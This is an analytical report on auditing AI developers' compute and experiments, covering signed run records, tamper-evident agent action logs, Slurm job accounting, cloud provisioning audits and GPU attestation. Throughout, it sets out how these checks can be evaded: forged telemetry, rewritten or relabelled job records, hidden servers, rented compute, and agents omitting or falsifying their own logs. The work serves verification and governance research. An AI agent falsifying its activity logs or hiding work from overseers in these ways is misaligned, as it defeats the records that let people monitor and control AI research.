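The second command starts the training program and observes it from outside, so the researcher doesn't have to change any code. K-Veritas hashes the source files, copies everything the program prints, and extracts metrics such as accuracy from that output. It also samples processor time, memory, GPU activity and disk use at regular intervals. When the run ends, it hashes the source files again, which reveals any file that changed during the run.

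The third command closes the session. K-Veritas combines the file hashes, printed output, metrics, hardware samples and a description of the software environment into a single SHA-256 digest. It sends only this 64-character digest to the signing server, so the server receives none of the code, results or training data. The server returns a signature made with a 4096-bit RSA key that the author never holds. K-Veritas then writes a PDF report, which anyone can check on a public web page.

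For example, one record from October 2026 covers a test of Mamba-370M, a small language model, on a single consumer graphics card. In 5 minutes and 15 seconds, K-Veritas took 3,136 hardware samples, about ten a second, and recorded 374 seconds of processor time and a peak GPU load of 97%. It hashed 84 source files, four of which the author withheld from the report. The printed results included an accuracy of 0.556 on LAMBADA, a test of word prediction.

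The hardware samples are meant to catch results reported without the computation needed to produce them. K-Veritas tests whether the processor, memory and GPU readings move together, as they would in one computation, and whether they fit the reported results. Short runs provide little data for these tests. In another October record, K-Veritas took eight samples during a 1.8-second evaluation and measured no processor time and no GPU activity. It reported that there was too little telemetry to judge. This is an improvement on the May version, which passed a six-second training run with a score of 0.80 even though it had flagged a result with almost no computation behind it.

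K-Veritas reads metrics from printed text, so the Mamba record is evidence that a program printed 0.556, but not necessarily that the model scored 0.556. A reader who has the source code can check how the program produced that number, but a reader who has only the hash of a withheld file cannot.

### Counting the runs that failed

Keita and Homan conceded in May that an author could cherry-pick by running a program many times and submitting only the signed record of the best attempt. The October version of K-Veritas addresses this with *run anchoring*, which registers every run under K-Veritas with the server when it ends, even if the run failed or the author interrupted it. The final report then gives the number of runs that took place and the number the author kept.

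The published record for llama2.c, a small open-source program for training and running language models, covers a longer job of 2 hours and 23 minutes. It lists one invocation and one kept run. If the anchoring worked as intended, the author did not start the training several times under K-Veritas and drop the bad attempts. The author may still have trained the model many times without K-Veritas.

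Take the researcher who is looking for the best of twelve learning rates. There are at least three ways to do the work:

| How the researcher works | Invocations reported | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Runs each of the twelve rates under K-Veritas | 12 | 1 |
| Writes one program that tries all twelve, and runs it under K-Veritas | 1 | 1 |
| Tries all twelve without K-Veritas, then repeats the best one with it | 1 | 1 |

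A reader would see the search in the first case. In the second, the source code and printed output would show it, unless the author withholds them. In the third, nothing in the record would show it, and the deception takes only one extra run. The Mamba and llama2.c records both show one invocation and one kept run, so a reader cannot tell from the counts which of these methods produced them.

Pre-registration would help here, because a record of a single run would look odd if the researchers had published a plan to test twelve learning rates before they started. Keita and Homan say that pre-registration doesn't make signed records unnecessary, as some of their critics might think. A plan commits the researcher to a procedure, while a signed record ties the reported numbers to a run, and a conference can require both.

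Another weak point is that K-Veritas sends the anchor when the run ends, so the observer must still be working and able to reach the server. An author who controls the machine could disconnect the network or cut the power before then. If K-Veritas also registered each run at its start, the server would at least have an unfinished entry for the author to explain.

### A bound on forgery

Keita and Homan also give a formal bound, which limits how easily an author can forge what the observer recorded. The reasoning behind such a bound is short. Let R be a recorded session and H(R) its digest, which the server has signed. Suppose the author wants a verifier to accept an altered session R′ that the author never submitted for signing. If R′ has the same digest as R, the author has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the digest is different, the author has to forge the server's signature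 on it. The chance of success is therefore at most the sum of two chances:

P(verifier accepts R′) ≤ P(hash collision) + P(forged signature)

Nobody knows a practical way to do either, so the total is close to zero. An author who tries to change an accuracy of 0.913 to 0.931 after sealing the report will almost certainly fail.

But the bound holds whether or not R is true. The hardware readings in R come from the author's own operating system. If the author modifies that system to report a busy GPU, the false reading goes into R, and the signature protects it just as it would a true one.

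The signing server cannot detect an invented session because it signs a digest without receiving the session itself. The digests of a real session and an invented one are both 64 random-looking characters. The server could refuse digests that don't come from a genuine copy of K-Veritas, but an author with full control of the machine can alter the program or imitate it. *Witnessd* (2026) describes the same problem with written documents. A person can generate a text with AI, invent its intermediate drafts afterwards, and sign a chain of hashes that nobody can distinguish from one produced by genuine writing.

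The following table sets out what K-Veritas can expose, mostly according to Keita and Homan's own list of attacks.

| What the author does | Can K-Veritas expose it? |
|---|---|
| Changes the numbers in the paper after the run | Yes, they don't match the signed record |
| Edits the training log after sealing the report | Yes, the signature fails |
| Drops failed runs made under K-Veritas | Yes, if the anchors reached the server |
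| Prints invented results from a trivial script | Often, because the hardware readings are too low |
| Prints invented results from a script that also keeps the GPU busy | No |
| Makes extra runs without K-Veritas | No |
| Alters the operating system or firmware | No |
| Steals the signing key | No |

Keita and Homan acknowledge most of these gaps. They plan to add hardware-backed attestation to deal with false readings from the operating system. They suggest guarding against key theft by splitting the signing among several independent services, changing keys regularly and commissioning outside audits. They also point out that signing a record doesn't fix a badly designed experiment.

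The K-Veritas paper answers the objection that determined cheats will find a way by arguing that signed records make cheating harder. According to the paper, an author who could otherwise invent a result in a text editor would have to run a real computation or compromise the core of an operating system. Imitating the K-Veritas program may turn out to be easier than either. Still, most people who might slightly change a number in a paper would not go to that trouble, so the argument seems right for them.

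### Logging an agent's action before it happens

AI agents now launch many experiments themselves, so a developer that reports how much of its research AI did needs records of what the agents were doing. The October version of K-Veritas includes a tool for making these records. Before a session begins, the operator chooses which kinds of action to record, such as launching a training job or editing a file. The server signs this list along with the session's identity and start time. When an agent attempts one of these actions, the tool adds an entry to a hash chain before letting the action proceed. At the end of the session, the server signs the last hash in the chain.

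This order of events gives *completeness by construction*, meaning that an agent can't take a designated action without a log entry. An ordinary log can miss an action because the software writes the entry after acting, or not at all. In this system, each entry names the agent that acted and the top-level agent it worked for, and when an agent creates a helper, the log identifies the helper too. A verifier could therefore trace a training job back through several layers of agents to the one that started the work.

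The guarantee covers only the actions on the list. If the list includes "run a shell command" but nothing more specific, one entry might record an agent starting a script that launches 500 training runs. The log would be complete, but the count of experiments would be wrong. Adding job launches to the list would make the count more accurate, as long as the agent has no other way of launching jobs.

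The log's value as evidence also depends on whom the verifier suspects. If the operator locks an agent out of the recording tool, the log is good evidence of what the agent did. But the operator can switch the tool off or start a second agent without it. As Keita and Homan describe the chain, the server signs its beginning and end, so an operator that controls the machine could rewrite the entries in between and recompute the hashes before the session closes.

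*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for agent logs rather than a tool that holds actions back. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. A record can contain the user's messages, the agent's replies and reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) used. It can also show whether the contributor of each range of lines in a file was human, AI, mixed or unknown, which is close to what Chan and colleagues want to measure.

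Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that signing a record doesn't make it true, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. An optional field names the recording software separately from the agent, so that a reader can judge how far to trust the record. A signer might also later dispute the date or claim that somebody stole the key. The draft relies on outside transparency services, which work much like certificate logs, to protect against this.

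*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a rival draft, separates the roles further by having the agent's operator issue the records and an independent custodian keep them. That would stop the operator from rewriting old records, but the operator would still write each one.

Neither draft is a standard yet. When Birkholz and colleagues presented their format to the IETF, they said that no standard for agent records worked across vendors and that they wanted to fill that gap. They posted a second version in August 2026, still as individuals, not on behalf of an IETF working group.

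### Effort, secrecy and early use

K-Veritas takes a single researcher little effort, which Keita and Homan compare to adding a logging library. They weigh that effort against the losses from retracted papers and from follow-up work on false results. They expect whoever runs the signing service to bear the larger expense, since a service at the scale of a conference would need permanent storage, protection against overload, and audits.

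Keeping an experiment's details secret is harder, because the report lists the hardware, run time and results, and includes the source files unless the author withholds them. For companies that object, Keita and Homan propose a minimal tier with only the final metrics, timestamps, software versions and random seeds. This might satisfy a conference, but the minimal tier doesn't require the number of chips each run used, which a regulator would need to add up GPU-hours.

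Agent logs expose far more. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts and tool results can contain passwords, access keys and personal data, and that even the pattern of token use may reveal something about a conversation. An AI laboratory's logs would also contain its research ideas. The draft recommends that operators keep records for at least 12 months, remove sensitive passages, and retain commitments so that somebody can check a record without storing all of its content. Some model providers encrypt their models' reasoning, so an auditor depends on the provider's cooperation, which is awkward if the auditor is investigating that provider.

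K-Veritas has had little use so far. In October 2026 its public registry held 43 records from nine fields, including robotics, databases and cryptography. The invented developer, at 480 experiments a day, would produce that many in just over two hours. Some of the records may come from Keita and Homan themselves. The Mamba test, which they describe as an independent reproduction of other people's code, ran on the same models of processor and graphics card as the examples in their May paper.

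The registry shows that the software works on ordinary research programs. It does not show how well the software resists cheating, and outsiders do not seem to have published any test of this. Keita and Homan hope that conferences will first make the records voluntary, with a badge for papers that include them, then expected, and finally required. They estimate that this will take three to eight years. They also predict that some colleagues will dismiss K-Veritas as "slop" without trying to understand it.

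The K-Veritas proposal addresses the objection that a central signing server would have too much power over which results count as science. An independent non-profit would control the standard, several signing services would be allowed, and reviewers would treat a record as advice, so they could still accept a paper that lacks one.

### When the whole company is under suspicion

K-Veritas is meant to catch people who claim computations that never happened. The invented developer instead wants to hide 21,600 computations that did happen. It can do this by running half of its experiments under K-Veritas and the other half without it. The server would then hold 21,600 anchors with valid signatures, and every record would be true. Keita and Homan acknowledge that an author who refuses to use the software leaves no record. Conference organisers can manage this problem by rejecting papers that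 have no record, but a company's internal experiments don't need anyone's approval.

The invented developer could also fake a run more easily than a student with one graphics card could. Keita and Homan argue that an author who writes a compute-heavy script to print chosen numbers is already doing most of the work of real research. That may be true of the student, but the developer has 2.16 million idle GPU-hours in 90 days and could keep a GPU busy for a day at negligible cost. Keita and Homan also treat tampering with the operating system as an attack by an unusually capable adversary, but the developer's engineers could do it easily because they maintain the operating systems on its cluster.

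A reader has the best chance of spotting a program that prints invented numbers by reading its source code, but an AI company would want to withhold nearly all of its code. A verifier could ask to see the code behind a random sample of records, and the signed hashes would prove that the company had not swapped the files since the hashes were signed. The company would still have to disclose some code, but much less than if it published everything.

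A company can even own its tracker. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy Neptune, whose software its researchers used to compare thousands of runs (OpenAI, 2025). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), OpenAI planned to keep the tools for itself and wind down access for others. This isn't suspicious, since a laboratory has good reason to want control of its most important research software. But the tracker's vendor can no longer serve as an outside source about the laboratory's runs.

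A company is in one respect easier to catch than an author who fakes a result alone, because more people would know. To hide 21,600 experiments from the observer, the company would need a second way of launching jobs, and any of the researchers who used it every day could report it. If AI research agents launched most of the jobs, fewer people would have to keep quiet, so this protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

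K-Veritas could be more useful to a company than to an outsider checking on it. Management could use it to check a team's results or to record what the company's agents do, since neither the team nor the agents need control of the machines. An outside verifier could build on this if a regulator ran the signing server. The regulator would then receive an anchor for every registered run as the run ended, and the company could not revise the count afterwards. The regulator would still have to find out whether there were unregistered runs. For that it needs a second count, most obviously from the scheduler that assigns the cluster's chips.

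## Slurm job accounting and the audit of compute totals

A cluster scheduler decides which programs get which chips, and when. Researchers submit jobs that state how many GPUs they need, and the scheduler queues each job until enough are free. It has to track who is using each chip so that it doesn't give the same one to two people. A developer can hardly run 10,000 shared GPUs without a scheduler, though it can easily do without an experiment tracker or K-Veritas.

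Slurm is a free scheduler that supercomputer centres and many AI clusters use. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters that Meta ran on Slurm, with about 24,000 GPUs between them. On these clusters, each project has a quota of GPUs, and Slurm ranks waiting jobs by several factors, such as the project's allocation and the job's age. Once a job has run for two hours, Slurm can interrupt it for a more urgent one, and no job may run for more than seven days. If a server fails, Slurm puts the job back in the queue under the same number.

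### What Slurm stores about a job

Slurm can send a record of every job to a database. The list of fields in a copy of the manual at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, or LLNL, includes the user, the account, the times of submission, start and end, the final state and the exit code. A newer copy from Debian also lists the resources that Slurm allocated. For one of the invented developer's average experiments, the record might contain:

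```
JobID      81204
JobName    lr-test-07
User       mchen
Account    pretraining-research
Submit     2026-10-05 08:12
Start      2026-10-05 09:00
End        2026-10-05 21:30
State      COMPLETED
ExitCode   0:0
AllocTRES  gres/gpu=8
```

A job that runs on eight GPUs for 12.5 hours uses 100 GPU-hours. Slurm doesn't track GPUs by default, according to the *sacctmgr* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, so whether the job's record includes a GPU count depends on the operator's settings.

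The record doesn't reliably show the job's purpose, so a verifier can only guess it from the job name, the account and any label the user added. The record also doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent launched the job, unless agents have their own logins. Slurm can store the script that started each job, which would help with both questions, but the operator has to turn this on.

### Who can change the records

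The developer's own administrators can change most of this. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* says that a user with Operator-level access can add, modify and remove any object in the database. The *sacctmgr* manual describes how to overwrite the resources recorded for a finished job, and warns that the original value is then permanently lost. Elsewhere, the manual omits resources from the fields that can change after a job ends, so the documentation is inconsistent. This inconsistency may not matter much, because Slurm keeps the records in an ordinary MySQL or MariaDB database, which anyone with full access can edit without going through Slurm.

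Changing a label is even simpler. The manual is clear that users can attach a text label to group related jobs, and that an administrator can rename that label after the jobs have finished. If the invented developer labelled its jobs this way, it could relabel 21,600 experiments as evaluations with a short command.

Some routine maintenance also changes the compute totals. If Slurm fails to record that a job ended, its database continues to list the job as running. An Operator can have Slurm repair such records, which normally sets the end time equal to the start time. A job that occupied eight GPUs for 12.5 hours would then appear to have used no GPU time.

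Records can also disappear. Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless the operator sets a time limit, which can be a matter of hours, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*. Slurm then deletes older records, and saves a copy first only if the operator has turned on archiving. Another setting stops Slurm from storing job information at all. Records can be lost by accident too, because Slurm starts to drop them if the database is unavailable long enough for the queue of waiting records to fill up.

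Slurm authenticates messages between its components, which protects the records from outsiders on the network, but SchedMD's documentation describes no hash or signature on the stored records. Slurm keeps a list of changes to accounts and users, and it can log who sent each request to the database, but the operator controls both and can delete them. The accounting exists to divide a cluster among its users, so its design relies on honest administrators.

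Employees may be a better safeguard than the software. According to SchedMD, users see only their own job records by default, but can request everyone else's unless administrators have restricted access. A researcher could notice that last month's jobs were missing. The developer could also send a witness a Merkle root of the job records each night, which would expose any later changes to them. Neither safeguard would help detect a job that Slurm never recorded.

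### Chips allocated and chips busy

Slurm counts GPU-hours for as long as a job reserves a GPU, even when the GPU is idle. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compared reserved time with actual use at Acme, a data centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory. In a test of a 7-billion-parameter model on the programming benchmark HumanEval, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time. The GPU sat idle for another 19.0% while CPUs checked the programs the model had written. The model ran for only about half of the time Slurm would count.

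A GPU's utilisation reading can also be misleading, because it mainly shows whether the chip was doing anything at all. The median reading was 97% in one of Acme's clusters and 99% in the other, but the chips' processing units had a median activity of only about 40%.

The operations in a training run can be counted in two ways, because training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, distinguishes model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

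A dishonest operator can attribute hidden work to recomputation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest limiting how many hardware FLOP an operator may claim for each model FLOP. They also give the option of counting active chip-hours instead, which avoids the problem but doesn't measure how much work the chips did.

### What job traces show

Published traces (collections of real job records) show that the number of jobs is a poor indicator of where the compute goes. Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of records from Meta, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. The Acme study covers March to August 2023, and the figures below come from Kalos, one of its two clusters.

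| Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: jobs smaller than one eight-GPU server | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| Kalos: evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Kalos: pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |

Many of these jobs produced nothing useful. In the larger of Meta's clusters, 60% of jobs finished normally, 24% failed because the program reported an error, and Slurm interrupted 10% to run more urgent work. At Acme, about 40% of jobs failed, and the median job lasted two minutes. A verifier counting experiments has to decide whether to include a job that crashed after 30 seconds because of a misspelt file name.

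Restarts make the job count even less certain. One 1,024-GPU job at Meta went back into the queue 35 times after server failures and kept the same job number each time. According to Debian's copy of the manual, a search for a job number returns only the latest record unless the user asks for duplicates, so an auditor might count one job or 36. A training run that lasts for weeks can also appear as several jobs with different numbers. Kokolis and colleagues had to group these jobs before they could study whole runs.

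Both traces predate 2025, and the job types at Acme are partly guessed from job names. Research agents have probably increased the number of small jobs since then.

A November 2026 paper on auditing AI models, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gives an example on a much smaller scale. Its main sweep tested 160 combinations of settings, which the researchers submitted to Slurm as 1,280 tasks containing 6,400 runs. A verifier could reasonably count this one study as 1, 160, 1,280 or 6,400 experiments.

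The sweep used 1,929.8 GPU-hours, counting only the runs behind the reported results. For an earlier sweep, the same paper gives totals that include failed attempts. The GPU-hours also exclude 13,200 small models that the researchers trained on ordinary processors. Eight of the 1,280 tasks are missing from the total because no accounting record survives, although the researchers had no apparent reason to hide them.

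### How counting rules change the answer

A developer can exploit this flexibility. Suppose the hypothetical developer normally submits one job for each of its 43,200 experiments, and the verifier counts jobs labelled "experiment".

| What the developer does | Experiments counted | GPU-hours labelled "experiment" |
|---|---|---|
| Submits one job per experiment | 43,200 | 4.32 million |
| Packs four experiments into each job | 10,800 | 4.32 million |
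| Splits each experiment into four jobs | 172,800 | 4.32 million |
| Labels half of the jobs "evaluation" | 21,600 | 2.16 million |
| Adds 100,000 two-minute jobs on one GPU each | 143,200 | 4.32 million |

None of these noticeably changes the cluster's total compute. The 100,000 extra jobs, each running for two minutes on one GPU, use about 3,300 GPU-hours, which the developer can take from the cluster's idle time. The median job at Acme also lasted two minutes.

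Honest engineers also combine and split jobs. Acme's engineers tested each version of a model on about 60 datasets and at first submitted a separate job for each dataset. They later wrote a system that combined short tests, split long ones, loaded the model through extra jobs and moved the scoring to jobs without GPUs. A set of 63 tests then finished 1.3 times as fast on one server and 1.8 times as fast on four. The new system changed the number of jobs but not the tests, so a sudden change in a developer's job count is weak evidence of cheating.

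Trivial jobs could be especially useful to a developer that wants to exaggerate how much of its research is done by AI. If agents launched half of the 43,200 experiments and then all of the 100,000 extra jobs, the agents' share of experiments would rise from 50% to 85%. Their share of the GPU-hours would stay at 50%, so a verifier that asked for both figures would notice the discrepancy.

A minimum size would also exclude the trivial jobs, but it would be hard to choose. A minimum of one full server would have excluded over 90% of Meta's jobs, and a developer could split larger experiments to get under it.

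### The compute provisioning audit

Totals are harder to manipulate than counts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a check on totals called a *compute provisioning audit*, first published in August 2026 as a tool for US export controls. The US government might let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if the company limits how much compute it supplies to certain customers. The audit would check whether the company had kept to that limit.

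The cloud company does most of the work. It collects its allocation logs, billing records and any measurements of utilisation, and calculates for each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The compute provider then adds up the accelerator-hours used by each customer's jobs and checks them against the total it billed. Twice a year it sends the results, with supporting records, to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor.

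The job in the example record was active for 45,000 seconds on 8 accelerators. With the peak speed used earlier for Nvidia's H800, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 0.25, the job comes to 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP.

Utilisation is the weakest part of the formula. If the company can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value or infer one from power consumption. A utilisation of 0.15 would give 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the same job, and 0.35 would give 1.2 × 10^20. The billed hours are the same either way, so comparing them with the logs would not reveal a false utilisation figure.

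*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, notes that counters inside the chips would give a more precise figure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might miss deliberate misreporting of FLOP. It proposes that each chip log its own operations and those of other chips that contributed data to the result. A log covering a million sources would take about 30 MB, which is small compared with the data that chips normally exchange.

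Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it for export controls or in other verification systems. They also rate it as relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, meaning that it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. These ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests. They acknowledge that most of their mechanisms depend partly on trusting the company, which could falsify the documents.

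The method suits a cloud company better than an AI developer with its own cluster. A cloud company that leaves hours out of its logs must either leave them off the bill too, and lose the money, or explain why the logs and the bill don't match. The customer also has a copy of the bill. A developer that owns its chips has no bill, or only an internal one that it can rewrite.

Even for a cloud company, a matching total may be weaker evidence than it looks. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) checks a month of billing for a site with 80 accelerators of five types, using a common unit for all five. The site could supply at most about 42,900 unit-hours. Multiplying by the measured utilisation of 78% gives 33,437, close to the roughly 33,000 the operator billed. This check is useful for finding billing errors, but an operator that controls the utilisation measurement can make the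 totals agree.

### Reconciling the invented developer's quarter

Accurate Slurm records would show jobs holding GPUs for 19.44 million of the hypothetical developer's 21.6 million GPU-hours. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such accounting aims to show that the declared uses leave too little compute for a violation. The paper rates the method as moderately feasible within a year.

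The verifier first needs to confirm that the 10,000 GPUs exist. It could compare purchase invoices with the developer's inventory and check serial numbers in the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend checking that the equipment works. They cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to hide that the real servers had gone to China. A developer hiding research would want to conceal extra GPUs, and an inspector won't find those by checking the serial numbers on the developer's own list, so the manufacturer's sales records would be more useful.

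Bills can provide a second total if the developer rents the cluster. Heim, Fist and colleagues distinguish on-demand servers, which cloud companies bill by periods from seconds to hours, from servers that customers reserve for days or months. An on-demand bill would cover the 19.44 million hours of actual use, and the false records from the earlier example would compare as follows:

| False record | Against installed capacity | Against an on-demand bill |
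|---|---|---|
| Entries deleted | 2.16 million hours missing | 2.16 million billed hours without a job |
| Moved to idle | Matches | 2.16 million billed hours without a job |
| Moved to training | Matches | Matches |
| Merged in pairs | Matches | Matches |

However, a developer that needs 10,000 GPUs for a whole quarter would probably reserve them. The bill would then be for 21.6 million GPU-hours regardless of use, and the verifier would learn nothing from the bill that it didn't already know from the number of GPUs.

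Recording the hidden experiments as idle time would raise the idle share from 10% to 20%, which would not look very suspicious. Meta's clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilisation, so 15% to 17% of their capacity went unused even though they were busy enough for jobs to queue. Power readings could help detect experiments recorded as idle time. Re-running part of the training could test whether it needed 15.12 million GPU-hours instead of 12.96 million. The verifier would have to read the job scripts to find merged entries.

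### What it costs to export and keep the records

Storing the job records would cost very little. Slurm can archive old records in files that hold up to 50,000 each, so the invented developer's experiments would fit in one file, and Meta's 4 million jobs would need about 80.

Utilisation measurements take up more space. Acme recorded hardware data every 15 seconds, and at that rate 10,000 GPUs produce about 5.2 billion readings of each quantity in 90 days. At eight bytes per reading, that is 41 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

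SchedMD also describes how to set up a separate archive server, which can load old records without a connection to the working cluster. A regulator could run one and receive new records every month. The developer would have to turn on GPU tracking and archiving beforehand, because a verifier cannot recover data that Slurm never kept.

Confidentiality would probably be a bigger problem than storage. Job names, user names and scripts can reveal what a company is researching and who is working on it. The developer could replace the names with random codes, but this would remove some of the information that the Acme study used to classify jobs. A verifier could instead receive commitments to the full records and ask to see a random sample.

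### One server is enough

A small project could easily go unnoticed in these totals. Eight H100s are more than developers needed for about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 analysis, yet running them for 90 days uses 17,280 GPU-hours, or 0.08% of the hypothetical developer's total.

Ordinary errors are larger than the number of GPU-hours the invented developer needs to hide. In the November 2026 sweep, 0.6% of the tasks had no surviving accounting record. If the developer lost track of the same share of its GPU-hours, the gap would be 135,000 GPU-hours, almost eight times what it needs to hide. An audit error of about 6%, which Dean and Larsen think is achievable, would be 75 times what it needs to hide.

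Kokolis and colleagues assume that a failure loses half an hour of work on average when a job saves its progress every hour. At that rate, the Meta job that restarted 35 times on 1,024 GPUs would have wasted 17,920 GPU-hours. A developer could hide a secret research project of that size by attributing its compute to repeated failures in a single training job.

The invented developer might not need to falsify a job record. Eight GPUs make up a single server in clusters like Meta's, and the developer has 1,250 such servers. An administrator could mark one as broken, so that Slurm stops sending jobs to it, and let a few researchers log in to it directly. At the failure rates of Meta's two clusters, between three and eight of the developer's servers would fail on a typical day anyway. A server marked as broken for three months might attract attention, but the developer could use a different one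 each week.

A whole research programme could need more than the eight chips in Barnett's estimate. The analysis covered only ideas that ended up in successful models, and nobody knows in advance which ideas those will be. The other half of the innovations also took more compute. But even ten secret eight-chip projects would use only 0.8% of the cluster.

### Compute rented elsewhere

The developer could also run the hidden experiments on rented GPUs, which would leave its own records true and complete. Moving all 21,600 experiments would require 1,000 GPUs for the whole quarter and cost about $6.5 million, assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour. A compute provisioning audit of the cloud company would have a good chance of detecting such a customer if the company reported honestly and the developer rented under its own name.

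Avellar and Grunewald expect customers to evade such audits by spreading work over several cloud companies. They suggest a system for the companies to share information, like the one US financial institutions use to detect fraud. They also recommend stricter identity checks, since a buyer can hide behind a shell company.

A small project would be much harder to find. Eight rented GPUs would cost about $52,000 for the quarter at the same price, and a contractor or a university partner could pay for them. Avellar and Grunewald would audit only customers above some threshold to keep the burden reasonable, and a customer with eight GPUs would probably fall below that threshold. They concede that some of the most dangerous uses of AI chips may not need exceptionally large amounts of compute.

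Cloud companies' reports would also not cover a server in the developer's own racks that Slurm lists as broken but that is still running. A verifier might learn more from that server's chips than from Slurm.

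## Nvidia's GPU attestation and fleet monitoring

Each recent Nvidia data-centre GPU holds its own secret key, which it can use to sign an attestation about its state. An administrator can mark an eight-GPU server as broken in Slurm or rewrite Slurm's database, but the GPUs can still sign attestations. Nobody can forge a GPU's signature as long as its key stays inside the chip.

### How a GPU identifies itself

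The manufacturer creates a different pair of keys for each chip. The secret key stays in the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. When the GPU starts, it hashes its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and some of its settings. Engineers call these hashes *measurements*.

To check the GPU, a verifier sends it a *challenge*, a long random number n that the verifier has never used before. The GPU returns its measurements, m1 to mk, and signs them together with the challenge:

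s = Sign(secret key, n ‖ m1 ‖ m2 ‖ … ‖ mk)

The verifier then checks that:

1. the manufacturer signed this GPU's certificate and hasn't revoked it;
2. the signature s is valid under the public key in the certificate;
3. the report contains the n that the verifier just sent;
4. the measurements match the reference values, which are the hashes of firmware that the manufacturer has approved.

Without the challenge, an operator could save a valid report in January, replace the firmware in February and present the January report in March.

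Nvidia offers this check as part of Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia explains in a technical post that an agent, a program on the server, collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia doesn't mention a challenge in the post, but a verifier relying on the result should supply one, because the operator controls the server on which the agent runs.

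For the invented developer, 10,000 successful attestations from 10,000 different keys would be good evidence that it has at least 10,000 genuine GPUs. A non-working replica with a copied serial-number sticker, like those in the Super Micro indictment, would fail attestation because it has no key.

### A genuine chip, approved firmware and a day's work

Nvidia's signed measurements support the claims that a chip is genuine and that it runs approved firmware. Discussions of attestation often conflate these with a third claim, that the chip did a certain amount of a certain kind of work, which the measurements do not support. A GPU that sat idle for 90 days and one that ran experiments the whole time can return identical measurements if both started with the same firmware.

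Fleet Intelligence also collects usage data, but separately from the integrity evidence. Its agent reads utilisation, power consumption, temperature, memory bandwidth and errors, then streams the readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the integrity evidence is signed with certificates on the device, but doesn't describe any such signature on the usage readings.

| What a verifier wants to know | What Fleet Intelligence collects | Does Nvidia describe it as signed by the GPU? |
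|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Attestation report | Yes |
| Does it run approved firmware? | Measurements in the same report | Yes |
| How busy was it? | Utilisation, power and memory readings | No |
| What was the work for? | Nothing direct | No |

This makes the usage readings about as trustworthy as the operator's other records. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects, but the hypothetical developer could also use the code to build a version that reports eight busy GPUs as idle.

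Another Nvidia product comes closer to identifying the work being run. Nvidia's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) describes adding k8s-aibom, an open-source program from Google, to Nvidia's software for clusters that run on Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers. The program lists the AI workloads it finds, with details such as the model and the software package. In Nvidia's test, it used an average of 0.22% of one processor core. The list would help an honest operator sort its compute into categories. But the program lists only the types of workload it recognises, and the operator chooses which parts of the cluster to include, so a dishonest operator could run hidden experiments in a part it had left out.

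### Confidential computing

Nvidia's attestation technology comes from *confidential computing*, which cloud customers use to keep data secret from the company that owns the servers. The customer's program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory. Before sending any data, the customer requests an attestation of the virtual machine's software from the processor and an attestation of the GPU's firmware from the GPU. If both pass, the two chips encrypt the data that moves between them. The cloud company's administrators can switch the server off, but they shouldn't be able to read what it is processing.

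A regulator could adapt this arrangement to produce usage records. It could approve a small program that starts jobs and counts their GPU-hours, have the developer run that program in a protected virtual machine, and use the attestation to check that nobody had altered it. The counts would be much harder to falsify than Slurm's, but they would cover only the jobs the program started. The regulator would therefore also need a way to rule out work on the same GPUs when the program wasn't running.

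Encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU slows some jobs. The slowdown depends mostly on how much data a job moves, so a long computation on data already in the GPU's memory slows only a little. If the slowdown averaged 5%, the invented developer would lose about 970,000 of its 19.44 million working GPU-hours in a quarter, worth $2.9 million at the rental price of $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

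Checking firmware without encrypting the work adds far less overhead. Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity checks daily or on demand. Daily checks on 10,000 GPUs come to 900,000 over 90 days. Even if each check tied up a GPU for ten seconds, they would use 2,500 GPU-hours, or about 0.01% of the cluster's capacity.

### Who has to use Fleet Intelligence

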